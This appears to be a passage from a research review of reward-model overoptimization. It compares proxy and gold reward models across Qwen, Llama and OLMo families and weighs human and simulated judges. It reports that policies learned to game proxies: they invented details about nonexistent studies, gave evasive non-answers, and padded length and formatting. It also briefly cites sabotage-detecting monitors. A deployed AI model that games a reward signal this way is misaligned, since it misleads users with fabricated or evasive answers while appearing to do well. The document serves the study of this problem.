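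Results with unrelated gold models also vary widely. On AlpacaFarm's instructions, ordinary RL lowered a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen policy's win rate against reference responses from 38% to 27%, measured by Ono and colleagues' Llama-based gold model, even with the KL penalty that gave the best gold win rate. On Reddit summaries, the same method raised a 3-billion-parameter Qwen policy's win rate from 36% to 90%, measured by GPT-4.1 Nano. Ahmed and colleagues, who used OPT models throughout, saw the gold score rise and then fall under PPO.

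Shared preference data is a separate problem from shared pretraining. Zhang and colleagues trained their gold model on half of a human preference dataset, for up to three passes, and then used it to relabel the same pairs for the proxy. If the gold model had memorized an annotator's error, it would repeat the error in the proxy's labels, and both models might then score similar responses wrongly. Relabeling pairs that were not in the gold model's training data would have avoided this.

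Zhang and colleagues also used the noisiest labels in the table. They sampled labels from the Bradley–Terry probabilities and then mislabeled 30% of pairs at random. The summarization proxy matched 76% of its validation labels, but if 30% of those labels had been reversed at random, even a perfect proxy could have matched only about 70%. Either the extra noise wasn't added to the validation labels, or "mislabeling" meant something milder than reversal, such as choosing the label at random. With PPO and no KL penalty, the gold score eventually fell on both datasets, but the heavy noise and the lack of a penalty could each have contributed.

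### Policies and proxies from three families

Wang and colleagues directly tested the effect of sharing a base model. They built policies and proxies from three small pretrained models, Qwen3 1.7B, Llama 3.2 1B and OLMo 2 1B, and trained all three policies to follow instructions using the same conversations. Each policy then wrote two responses to each of 20,000 prompts. Two 8-billion-parameter gold models, one based on Qwen3 and the other on Llama 3.1, scored all six responses to each prompt. When comparing two responses, they always labeled the one with the higher average gold score as preferred, and they dropped pairs whose scores differed by less than 0.1 standard deviations. Dropping these close pairs made the labels even cleaner than those of Gao and colleagues.

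Every proxy was trained on this common pool, so none had more training on its own family's responses than the others had. Differences in accuracy also complicated the comparison. With 20,000 training pairs, the Qwen proxy ranked 86.6% of held-out pairs correctly, compared with about 79% for the other two. Wang and colleagues therefore trained another set of Qwen proxies on only 3,000 pairs, which lowered their accuracy to 79.5%.

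The first experiment used best-of-n with every combination of policy and proxy. The table shows the results at n = 64. The premium is how much more a proxy overrates, relative to the gold score, responses from its own family than those from other families. The next column is the capture index for same-family combinations minus that for cross-family ones.

| Training pairs per proxy | Same-family premium (standard deviations) | Difference in capture index (percentage points) | Average capture index |
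|---|---|---|---|
| 5,000 | 0.13 | −0.2 | 42% |
| 20,000 | 0.17 | 2.7 | 25% |
| 80,000 | 0.12 | 0.7 | 17% |
| Matched for accuracy | 0.11 | 0.6 | – |

Proxies overrated their own family's responses by 0.1 to 0.2 standard deviations, but this hardly affected overoptimization. The bias was present at n = 1 and barely changed as n grew to 256. A fixed bias doesn't change how a policy's own responses rank, so it matters only when someone uses the reward model to compare policies from different families.

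The amount of training data had a much larger effect than kinship. Going from 5,000 to 80,000 pairs cut the average capture index by 25 points, while kinship changed it by at most 2.7 points (95% interval 2.1 to 3.3). That 2.7-point difference is small but probably not due to chance.

Part of the premium seems to come from the proxies' tendency to overrate responses to which their own pretrained model assigned high probability. All the proxies showed this tendency, and it was slightly stronger within a family. After Wang and colleagues controlled for gold score, the premium was 0.11 for Llama but −0.05 for OLMo, so the OLMo proxy slightly underrated its own family.

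Imperfect correlation between the proxy and gold scores can explain most of the gap under best-of-n. The accuracy-matched Qwen and Llama proxies that Wang and colleagues used for RL had a correlation of about 0.71 with the gold score. If both scores are Gaussian with unit variance, the gold score gains 0.71 for each point of proxy gain, which gives a capture index of 29%. The four combinations of Qwen and Llama policies and proxies averaged 31% at 4 nats. The match could be partly luck, because best-of-n compares responses to the same prompt, while the correlation was measured across many prompts. Even so, it leaves little of the gap to be explained by a shared base model or training data.

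### Whether RL exploits a related proxy more

Shared pretraining could matter more in RL than in best-of-n, because a policy that shares a proxy's pretraining might more easily learn what the proxy overrates. Wang and colleagues tested this with Qwen and Llama, training each policy against each proxy with three random seeds. Each run lasted 600 steps with a KL penalty of 0.005. The table gives the capture index for each combination.

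| Policy | Proxy | Best-of-n at 4 nats | RL at 4 nats | RL at the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen | Qwen | 24% | 14% | 41% |
| Qwen | Llama | 28% | −14% | 43% |
| Llama | Qwen | 37% | 45% | 61% |
| Llama | Llama | 34% | 17% | 66% |

A negative capture index means that the gold score rose more than the proxy score. At 4 nats, Wang and colleagues found large differences between combinations under RL, but kinship does not explain them. The capture index was 28 points higher with the Qwen proxy than with the Llama proxy for either policy, and 31 points higher for the Llama policy than for the Qwen policy with either proxy. Adding these two effects reproduces all four results without any effect of kinship.

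Wang and colleagues estimate the effect of kinship under RL at 0.2 percentage points, with a 95% interval from −10.0 to 10.1. They estimate that the effect is 3.2 points higher under RL than under best-of-n, with an interval from −7.2 to 13.1. The experiment therefore rules out a large increase but not a moderate one. Between 4 and 64 nats, the estimated effect of kinship stayed within about 2 points of zero. These results come from two families of small models, so larger models could behave differently.

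By the end of training, the capture index depended more on the policy than on the proxy. It was 61% and 66% for the Llama policies, compared with 41% and 43% for the Qwen policies. Wang and colleagues suggest that the Llama policy started weaker and had less real quality to gain, though a weaker policy might be expected to have more room to improve. The Llama policies also drifted further, to 179 and 261 nats, compared with 112 and 119 for Qwen, which gave them more opportunity to exploit the proxy.

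The gold score leveled off in these runs rather than collapsing. In an exploratory run, however, weakening the KL penalty to 0.001 led to a small drop of 0.07 standard deviations.

Combining proxies from different families also had mixed results. Wang and colleagues trained a Qwen policy against the lower of the scores from a Qwen proxy and a Llama proxy. Two Gemma 4 models, used as outside judges, compared the final responses with those of the starting policy.

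| Training signal | Gold score | Capture index | Judges' win rate | Length (tokens) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen proxy | 1.67 | 41% | 66.6% | 424 |
| Lower of Qwen and Llama proxies | 1.78 | 22% | 61.4% | 728 |
| Qwen proxy with a length penalty | 1.27 | 60% | 60.4% | 152 |

The cross-family ensemble did better than the single proxy on gold score and capture index, but the judges gave it a lower win rate. This may be because the gold models share some of the proxies' errors. They come from the same two families as the proxies, so a policy that scores well on both proxies may also score well on the gold models because of those shared errors. A simple preference for short responses does not explain the judges' result, because they also gave a lower win rate to the policy with the length penalty. The evidence is thin because Wang and colleagues trained only two ensemble policies, and the judges'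 win rates for them had a standard deviation of 3.3 points.

These results should reassure a developer who wants to use a reward model from the policy's own family, but they do not show whether a gold model from the *proxy's* family hides overoptimization. Wang and colleagues used the same pair of gold models throughout, so any errors those models share with a proxy affect the measured gap regardless of the policy.

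### Same labels, different mistakes

Pretraining can affect what a reward model gets wrong even when its accuracy and source of labels stay the same. Wang and colleagues ran RL against a Qwen proxy and a Llama proxy that each ranked 79.8% of held-out pairs correctly. The two proxies produced policies with very different behaviors.

Wang and colleagues asked each policy about roughly 300 nonexistent studies, laws, novels and other things, for which the honest response is that it cannot verify them. They also asked 300 ordinary factual questions. A Gemma model classified the responses.

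| Policy | Proxy | Invents details about nonexistent things | Leaves factual questions unanswered | Answers factual questions correctly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen | None (before RL) | 83% | 10% | 41% |
| Qwen | Qwen | 97% | 10% | 35% |
| Qwen | Llama | 17% | 67% | 21% |
| Llama | None (before RL) | 95% | 21% | 35% |
| Llama | Qwen | 100% | 10% | 30% |
| Llama | Llama | 30% | 98% | 2% |

Training against the Qwen proxy led both policies to invent details almost every time. Training against the Llama proxy led them to avoid answering, typically by explaining how the user could look up the answer. The proxies' scores explain the difference. Before RL, the Qwen proxy scored invented details 0.46 to 0.73 standard deviations above honest uncertainty. The Llama proxy did not score the Qwen policy's invented details above honest uncertainty, and after RL it gave higher scores to that policy's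 evasive responses.

The proxies also rewarded different styles. With the Qwen policy and Qwen proxy, formatting such as headings and bullet points accounted for 35% of the growth in the proxy–gold gap. With the Llama proxy, formatting accounted for at most 4%, and lists of outside resources accounted for about 5%. Longer responses were associated with another 14% to 30% of the growth, depending on the combination of policy and proxy. The Qwen policy's responses lengthened the most, from 218 to 847 tokens, when it trained against the Llama proxy.

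Agreement with a user's mistaken suggestion did not follow this pattern. Neither proxy scored agreement much differently from disagreement, although the gold score was much lower when a policy agreed. RL left this tendency almost unchanged. The policies learned the habits that raised their proxy scores, but not every mistake that the proxies failed to penalize.

Pretraining may not be the only cause of these differences. Wang and colleagues trained the Qwen proxy on 3,000 pairs and the Llama proxy on 20,000 so that their accuracies would match. A reward model trained on less data may rely more on simple signs of quality, such as formatting. Training both proxies on the same number of pairs would remove this difference but bring back the difference in accuracy.

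The gold models did give lower scores to many of these failures. In responses from the starting policies, they scored invented details 0.8 to 1.1 standard deviations below honest uncertainty. But the prompts used for the main gold score rarely included questions about nonexistent things or with false premises. The average gold score could therefore level off high while the Llama policy's correct answers fell from 35% to 2%. This kind of failure comes from the choice of test prompts, not shared error, so human judges reading responses to the same prompts would probably have missed it too.

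Other work also suggests that reward models keep some preferences from pretraining. Wang and colleagues cite *Reward models inherit value biases from pretraining* (Christian and colleagues, 2026) for the finding that reward models trained on the same preference data still inherit different values. A gold model that inherits the same values as the proxy will not penalize a policy for exploiting them, but a gold model from another family might.

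Models from different families can also be related through their training data. Wang and colleagues cite *Preference leakage* (Li and colleagues, 2026) for the finding that language-model judges favor models trained on data from models related to the judge. This could affect some experiments that appear to use unrelated models. For example, Ono and colleagues fine-tuned their AlpacaFarm policies on demonstrations written by an older OpenAI model. For the larger policy, they used a gold model from a different family, OpenAI's GPT-4.1 Nano, which is related to the model that wrote the demonstrations. That older model also wrote the reference responses, so it is hard to say which way any favoritism would shift the win rate.

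Pinto (2026), as Wang and colleagues describe the work, found that models monitoring other models for sabotage were better at detecting attacks from the model family on which they had been calibrated. Wang and colleagues' proxies all learned from equal amounts of text from each family, and they showed no consistent advantage with their own family. Wang and colleagues take the two results to suggest that experience with a family's outputs matters more than shared pretraining.

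### Agreement between the two gold models

Using gold models from two families partly checks for shared errors. If the Qwen-based gold model shared many errors with the Qwen proxies, the results should change when the Llama-based model replaces it. Wang and colleagues report that their findings on kinship point in the same direction with either gold model alone, though they do not give separate figures.

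The few figures they give suggest that the effect is small on ordinary responses. Each proxy's correlations with the two gold models differed by at most 0.03, which would change the capture index by about 3 points in the Gaussian model. The Qwen-based gold model scored Qwen responses about 0.05 standard deviations higher than the Llama-based one did. The Llama-based model showed no bias toward Llama responses. But shared errors should matter most on the unusual responses that optimization produces, and neither comparison focuses on those responses.

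The two gold models could also share errors unrelated to their families. They agree with each other on 91.4% of pairs, but their averaged score agrees less often with outside judges. It agrees with the two Gemma models on 85.4% and 86.4% of pairs, and with Claude Haiku 5.5 on 87.0% of the pairs where that judge reaches a decision.

A rough calculation shows how much error the gold models might share. Suppose each gold model and each judge is wrong equally often, and the gold models' errors are independent of the judges' errors. An agreement rate of 86% between a gold model and a judge then means that each is wrong on about 7.6% of pairs. If the two gold models also erred independently of each other, they would both be wrong on only 0.6% of pairs. But they agree on 91.4% of pairs, which means they must both be wrong on about 3.3%. Each gold model would then share more than 40% of its errors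 with the other.

The gold models might instead agree more often because they are more accurate. If their errors were independent, each would be wrong on 4.5% of pairs, and the judges would have to be wrong on about 10%. Two judges with independent errors at that rate would agree on 81% of pairs, but the two Gemma models agree on about 88%, so in this case the judges would share many errors. We can't tell from the agreement rates alone which explanation is right, and both could be partly true.

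The two gold models may share errors that come from common training data. Both belong to the Skywork-Reward-V2 series, whose paper is about curating preference data on a large scale, so they probably learned from many of the same comparisons. If so, averaging them reduces errors that come from Qwen or Llama pretraining, but not errors both models learned from the preference data.

This would also make swapping one gold model for the other less informative. If both gold models had learned from their common data to overrate long responses, for example, the measured gap would be too small with either one, and the two results would agree.

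### Splitting the human comparisons

*Training a helpful and harmless assistant with reinforcement learning from human feedback* (Bai et al., 2022) avoids some of this overlap by splitting a set of human comparisons in half and training a separate preference model, another name for a reward model, on each half, though both start from the same base model. One can then serve as the proxy while the other measures how much of the proxy gain carries over.

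Splitting the data removes two sources of shared error. The models no longer train on the same accidental mistakes on individual pairs, as they could in Zhang and colleagues' setup. The second model also does not label the proxy's training data, so its errors cannot reach the proxy's labels.

The proxy and gold models share errors from their common base model and from the labelers' common habits, so the gap between the two models' scores will usually understate the gap between the proxy and careful human judgment.

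The second model does not have to be larger or more accurate than the proxy. Its errors will average out where they are independent of the proxy's, though a noisier model needs more test prompts.

### Separating family from other shared errors

None of the experiments above tests gold models from the proxy's family and from another family against human judgments. Eisenstein and colleagues came close by varying whether the judge shared the proxy's pretraining, but their judges were reward models trained on the same human comparisons as the proxy.

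Researchers could run a first version of the missing test with Wang and colleagues' models, without any new training. They could use best-of-n with the Qwen proxy, score the selected responses with each gold model, and then repeat the process with the Llama proxy. If a shared family hides overoptimization, the average capture index should be lower when the proxy and gold model come from the same family. The test needs both proxies and both gold models because otherwise the result could reflect a difference in quality between the gold models. Wang and colleagues plan to release their proxies and responses, so other researchers could make this comparison.

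A full test would need new human data. Researchers could split a set of human comparisons in half, using one half to train a proxy from each of two model families, matched for accuracy, and the other half to train a gold model from each family. Both gold models would learn from the same comparisons, so they would differ only in pretraining. Neither would be easier to imitate, because the proxies would learn from people and not from a gold model. Using a policy from a third family would keep its relationship to either of the two families from affecting the result.

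After the policy is optimized against each proxy, people and both gold models would compare its new responses with those of the starting policy, using win rates to put all the judgments on the same scale. Suppose the gold model from the proxy's family preferred the new responses on 75% of prompts, the other gold model on 70%, and people on 62%. If the pattern held for both proxies, the 5-point difference between the gold models would measure how much a shared family inflates the policy's win rate. The 8-point difference between the second gold model and people would include errors common to both gold models, such as biases learned from the human labels.

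Human inconsistency could also explain some of those 8 points, because random errors pull a win rate towards 50%. Asking several people about each pair and using the majority vote would reduce this problem. Judging responses to 2,500 prompts for each policy would give a standard error of about 1 percentage point, small enough to detect the 5-point difference in this example.

The researchers should also include a gold model that starts from the same pretrained network as the proxy. If much overoptimization went undetected only when the two models shared that exact starting point, Gao and colleagues' use of GPT-3 models for both proxy and gold would be less of a concern than it might seem, because the models differed in size.

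## Checks with human labels and outside judges

A gold model's scores don't reveal the errors it shares with the proxy, so some researchers have asked people, or judges that played no part in the labeling, to compare optimized responses. Human judges also see quality rise and then stall or fall, even when nobody has flipped any labels, so overoptimization also happens outside synthetic experiments. But the human checks are few and small, and they don't show how much of the fall comes from annotators' random errors, from tastes the annotators share, or from too little data.

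### Human labels and human judges

Stiennon and colleagues (2020) flipped no labels, yet human judges found that heavy optimization made the summaries worse. The labelers were also unusually careful. The researchers trained them, answered their questions in a shared chat room and monitored their work, and the labelers agreed with the researchers on 77% of comparisons. Careless labeling therefore probably did not cause the decline.

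The same paper includes a case of overoptimization that label noise can't have caused. ROUGE is a formula that scores a summary by the words and phrases it shares with a human-written one. When Stiennon and colleagues used best-of-n to select summaries with high ROUGE scores, labelers' preference for them peaked sooner than with any of the reward models, and at a much lower level. ROUGE isn't trained on annotators' choices, and its systematic errors were enough to produce a peak in human preference.

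Dubois and colleagues also saw the win rate rise and then fall in their run with human labels. Crowdworkers compared each policy's answers to 805 instructions with Davinci003's, and PPO's win rate peaked after 40 to 80 steps of a 390-step run.

For best-of-n, the reported human win rates level off rather than fall. Best-of-16 won 51% of comparisons and best-of-1,024 won 50.7%, compared with 44% for the starting policy. Going from 16 to 1,024 samples raises the KL divergence from about 1.8 to 5.9 nats, but it produced no detectable gain in the human win rate. Each win rate has a standard error of almost 2 percentage points, so a small rise or fall could have gone unnoticed.

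These results come from old, small models, with policies of at most 7 billion parameters. The AlpacaFarm instructions were simple requests with no follow-up questions. The AlpacaFarm validation relied on only 13 crowdworkers, whom the researchers had selected for agreeing with them on a 25-question test.

### Noise, shared tastes or too little data

The human-labeled reward model in AlpacaFarm had all three problems. It had only 10,000 labels, their estimated error rate was 27%, and the annotators had strong stylistic preferences. They chose the longer response 62% of the time and the response with a list 69% of the time. Dubois and colleagues suspect that the annotators' variability partly caused the fall, but they did not vary the three factors separately with human labels.

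A preference is especially hard to detect when labelers and judges share it. If both slightly overvalue long answers, for example, padding raises the win rate. Responses averaged 278 characters before optimization, 570 with best-of-16 and 637 with PPO. (The paper gives the last figure in tokens, but responses were capped at 300 tokens, so it is presumably in characters.)

One comparison suggests that this happened. The human judges gave the 7-billion-parameter PPO policy a win rate of 55% and ChatGPT 53%. Dubois and colleagues think ChatGPT probably did worse because they had asked it for short responses, which the annotators liked less, and not because their small model was really better. On a related benchmark with a simulated judge and no length limit, ChatGPT scored 89% and the PPO policy 44%. A human win rate is therefore an imperfect measure of quality, though it is better evidence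 than a gold score.

Reward models can also favor longer text more strongly than people do. Stiennon and colleagues asked labelers to make small edits that improved summaries, then had other people choose between the original and edited versions. People preferred the edited version 84% of the time, and a 6.7-billion-parameter reward model scored it higher 83% of the time. But when the edit made the summary shorter, people preferred the edited version 76% of the time, while the reward model scored it higher only 63% of the time.

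Human judges can catch this exaggeration because they will eventually dislike the extra length that the reward model keeps rewarding, but they will miss any preference for length that they share with the labelers. In the summarization experiment, controlling for length lowered the optimized policies' win rate against human-written summaries by about 5 points, though people still preferred the larger policy's summaries about 65% of the time.

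Too little data is hard to rule out as the cause of a fall because accuracy improves slowly as data are added. In tests with 8,000 to 64,000 comparisons, each doubling raised the accuracy of Stiennon and colleagues' reward models by only about 1.1 points. A developer who doubled the dataset and still saw a fall couldn't conclude that the dataset was now large enough.

### Simulated labels judged by people

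Dubois and colleagues also tested whether policies trained on simulated labels would please human judges. These judges had not produced the labels, so they could catch errors that the simulated annotators shared with the reward model. The table gives human-judged win rates against Davinci003.

| Source of training labels | Optimization method | Human win rate |
|---|---|---|
| Crowdworkers | PPO | 55% |
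| Crowdworkers | Best-of-16 | 51% |
| Single GPT-4 prompt | PPO | 50% |
| None (starting policy) | None | 44% |
| 13 simulated annotators, 25% flips | PPO | 43% |

According to simulated annotators, PPO training on the noisy simulated labels raised the policy's win rate from 37% to 47%, but human judges rated the trained policy no better than the starting policy. Sampling error is unlikely to explain so large a difference.

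The simulated judges were the same 13 annotators that had labeled the training data, but without the label flips, so the policy had already learned to satisfy their preferences. Eisenstein and colleagues found a difference in the same direction when they used PaLM-2 as the judge instead of a model trained on the proxies' data. Wang and colleagues' outside judges rated a cross-family ensemble lower than its gold score suggested.

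Differences in taste can't be the whole explanation, because the policy trained on the single GPT-4 prompt did improve by human standards. The majority vote of four simulated annotators from the pool differed from that of four people on 35% to 38% of pairs, compared with 33% for one of the best GPT-4 prompts. By this measure, the pool's tastes were only slightly further from people's than GPT-4's were. But the pool's labels were much noisier, which probably accounts for much of the 7-point difference between the two policies.

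Dubois and colleagues describe a trade-off between imitating human training faithfully and training a good policy. To imitate human training, a simulator has to reproduce overoptimization, which in their experiments required noisy labels. But noisy labels produce a worse reward model, and optimizing against that model produces a worse policy. They recommend the noisy simulator for choosing between training methods, because its ranking of methods closely matched the ranking obtained with people (a rank correlation of 0.98). They recommend a single consistent annotator for training a policy that people will use.

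This is sensible advice, but the trade-off doesn't always hold for noisy labels. Human labels were much noisier than the GPT-4 labels, yet they trained the best policy in the table. This is probably because the labelers and judges were crowdworkers recruited in the same way, so the policy was optimized for the tastes by which it was later judged. That advantage seems to have outweighed the extra noise. However, the 5-point lead over the GPT-4-trained policy is only about twice its standard error, so the experiment needs to be repeated.

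### GPT-4o in place of people

In a more recent check, Dai and colleagues used GPT-4o to imitate human judges because collecting human judgments throughout training would have been slow and expensive. They describe this as human evaluation, although no people took part.

In the paper that introduced behavior-supported policy optimization (BSPO), researchers trained a 7-billion-parameter reward model on UltraFeedback, a public preference dataset, and optimized the Alpaca-7B policy against it in three ways. The first was plain PPO, the second used the lowest score from an ensemble of reward models, and the third was BSPO, which penalizes the policy for choosing tokens that are very unlikely under a model of the reward training data. GPT-4o compared the resulting policies with the starting policy at two points in training.

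| Method | Win rate at step 79 | Win rate at step 158 |
|---|---|---|
| Plain PPO | 50.8% | 46.8% |
| Lowest score from an ensemble | 53.2% | 51.8% |
| BSPO | 57.5% | 61.5% |

Dai and colleagues overstate their result when they say that plain PPO improved by step 79 and suffered a "severe decline" by step 158. The improvement was less than 1 percentage point and the decline was 4 points. They don't give the number of comparisons, but most of their published win rates are multiples of 1/252 or 1/504, which suggests about 250 test prompts. A win rate near 50% would then have a standard error of about 3 points, so both the improvement and the decline could be due to chance.

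BSPO's advantage is much clearer. At step 158, its win rate against the starting policy was more than three standard errors above 50%, and it beat plain PPO on 63% of prompts. Both methods used the same preference data, so these results support the view that plain PPO was exploiting the reward model on unfamiliar responses, even if plain PPO's decline can't be measured precisely.

GPT-4o was also not very independent of the reward model, because GPT-4, an earlier model from the same developer, supplied the preference labels in UltraFeedback. Any preferences that the two OpenAI models share would have entered the reward model through its training data, and GPT-4o would not have penalized them as a judge. If there were such preferences, human judges might have found a larger decline.

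### Correct answers as the judge

Kim, Kang and colleagues (2025) chose mathematics for *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation Through the Lens of Reward Overoptimization* because people agree on whether a final answer is correct, whereas they may not share a preference between two essays. They tested 14 published reward models on 500 problems, using best-of-n with up to 1,024 solutions per problem. Another reward model, built on Qwen2.5 7B, served as the gold model, and the answer key served as a second, independent judge.

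They measured overoptimization by the area between two fitted curves. With x as the square root of the KL divergence, f(x) as the judge's score and g(x) as the proxy score, the measure is

$$\gamma = \frac{\int_0^k |f(x)-g(x)|\,dx}{\int_0^k f(x)\,dx}$$

where k marks the end of the optimization range. A γ of 0 means that the curves coincide. If the proxy curve is 50% higher than the judge's curve throughout, γ is 0.5. Like the proxy–gold gap, γ can be large even if the judge's score never falls.

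The gold model and the answer key seem to rank the reward models similarly. Kim and colleagues designed 16 accuracy tests for reward models and calculated how well each test predicted γ. With Llama-3-8B-Instruct as the policy, switching between the gold model and the answer key as judge changed the share of variation in γ that each test explained by less than 1 percentage point. With a policy based on Mistral 7B, all 16 tests explained more of the variation when the answer key was the judge, by 1 to 11 points. The tests measure whether a reward model scores correct solutions above incorrect ones, so this pattern suggests that the gold model made some errors.

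This result supports using a gold model to decide which of several proxies is safest, but it is much weaker evidence about the amount of overoptimization. If γ were twice as large under the answer key as under the gold model for every reward model, each test would explain exactly as much of the variation as before. A gold model can therefore rank proxies well and still understate overoptimization by half.

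The result also does not carry over directly to open-ended writing. Correct mathematics is a fairly definite target for a gold model to learn to recognize, while essays and advice are harder to judge, partly because people want different things from them.

### Disagreement that isn't error

Two people can disagree about a pair of responses because one prefers detail and the other brevity, and both may stand by their choices after careful thought. Random label flips model every disagreement as a mistake. The table compares two invented groups of annotators who choose between detailed and brief responses.

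| | Everyone prefers detail but chooses wrongly 30% of the time | 70% of people always prefer detail and 30% always prefer brevity |
|---|---|---|
| Two people agree about a pair | 58% | 58% |
| One person gives the same answer twice | 58% | 100% |
| People better served by the detailed response | 100% | 70% |

With one label per pair, 70% of labels favor the detailed response in both groups, so a reward model would learn the same score difference from either one, log(0.7/0.3) or about 0.85. If nothing else separated the responses, best-of-n with a large n would almost always choose the detailed one. That is right for the first group, but it gives 30% of the second group responses they like less.

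More labels would help only the first group, where they would increase the reward model's confidence in a preference that everyone shares. In the second group, they would make the estimate of the 70–30 split more precise but leave the minority no more satisfied.

Changing the judges can also reverse the result when people differ in taste. If only 40% of a new panel preferred detail, most of its members would say that optimization had made the responses worse. Random errors can't reverse a majority as long as the flip rate is below one half. A low score from an outside panel may therefore mean either that the policy exploited errors in the reward model, or that it gave the first panel what it wanted and the second panel wants something else.

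Some of the disagreement in AlpacaFarm was probably of this kind. The instructions asked annotators to decide by their own preference and "based on your aesthetics", giving a choice between two poems as an example. Some pairs differed in little more than punctuation. In about 18% of comparisons, annotators said their choice was only slightly better. Dubois and colleagues treated these choices like any other label, but disagreement over such near-ties does little harm.

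Stiennon and colleagues took the opposite approach and trained labelers to apply the researchers' idea of a good summary. The researchers agreed with each other on only about 73% of comparisons, no more often than the labelers agreed with them. Since the researchers wrote the criteria, carelessness and misunderstanding are unlikely to explain all of this disagreement. Human judges saw quality rise and fall in both experiments, so the pattern doesn't depend on letting annotators follow personal tastes.

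AlpacaFarm reports no visible fall in the win rate with its pool of simulated annotators, two of which had opposite preferences about length, until random label flips were added. This is weak evidence that stable differences in taste contribute less to overoptimization than random errors do, though the simulated annotators' tastes varied much less than people's do.

Stiennon and colleagues argue that when people disagree about how a model should behave, researchers' labels are probably the wrong gold standard, and that developers should hire labelers from the groups the model will affect. A gold model that gives each response a single score can't represent such disagreement. To measure it, researchers would need to show the same people the same pairs more than once. People who contradict themselves add noise, which repeated or additional labels can average out. But if people consistently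 contradict each other, they want different responses, and no amount of extra labeling will produce one score that suits them all.
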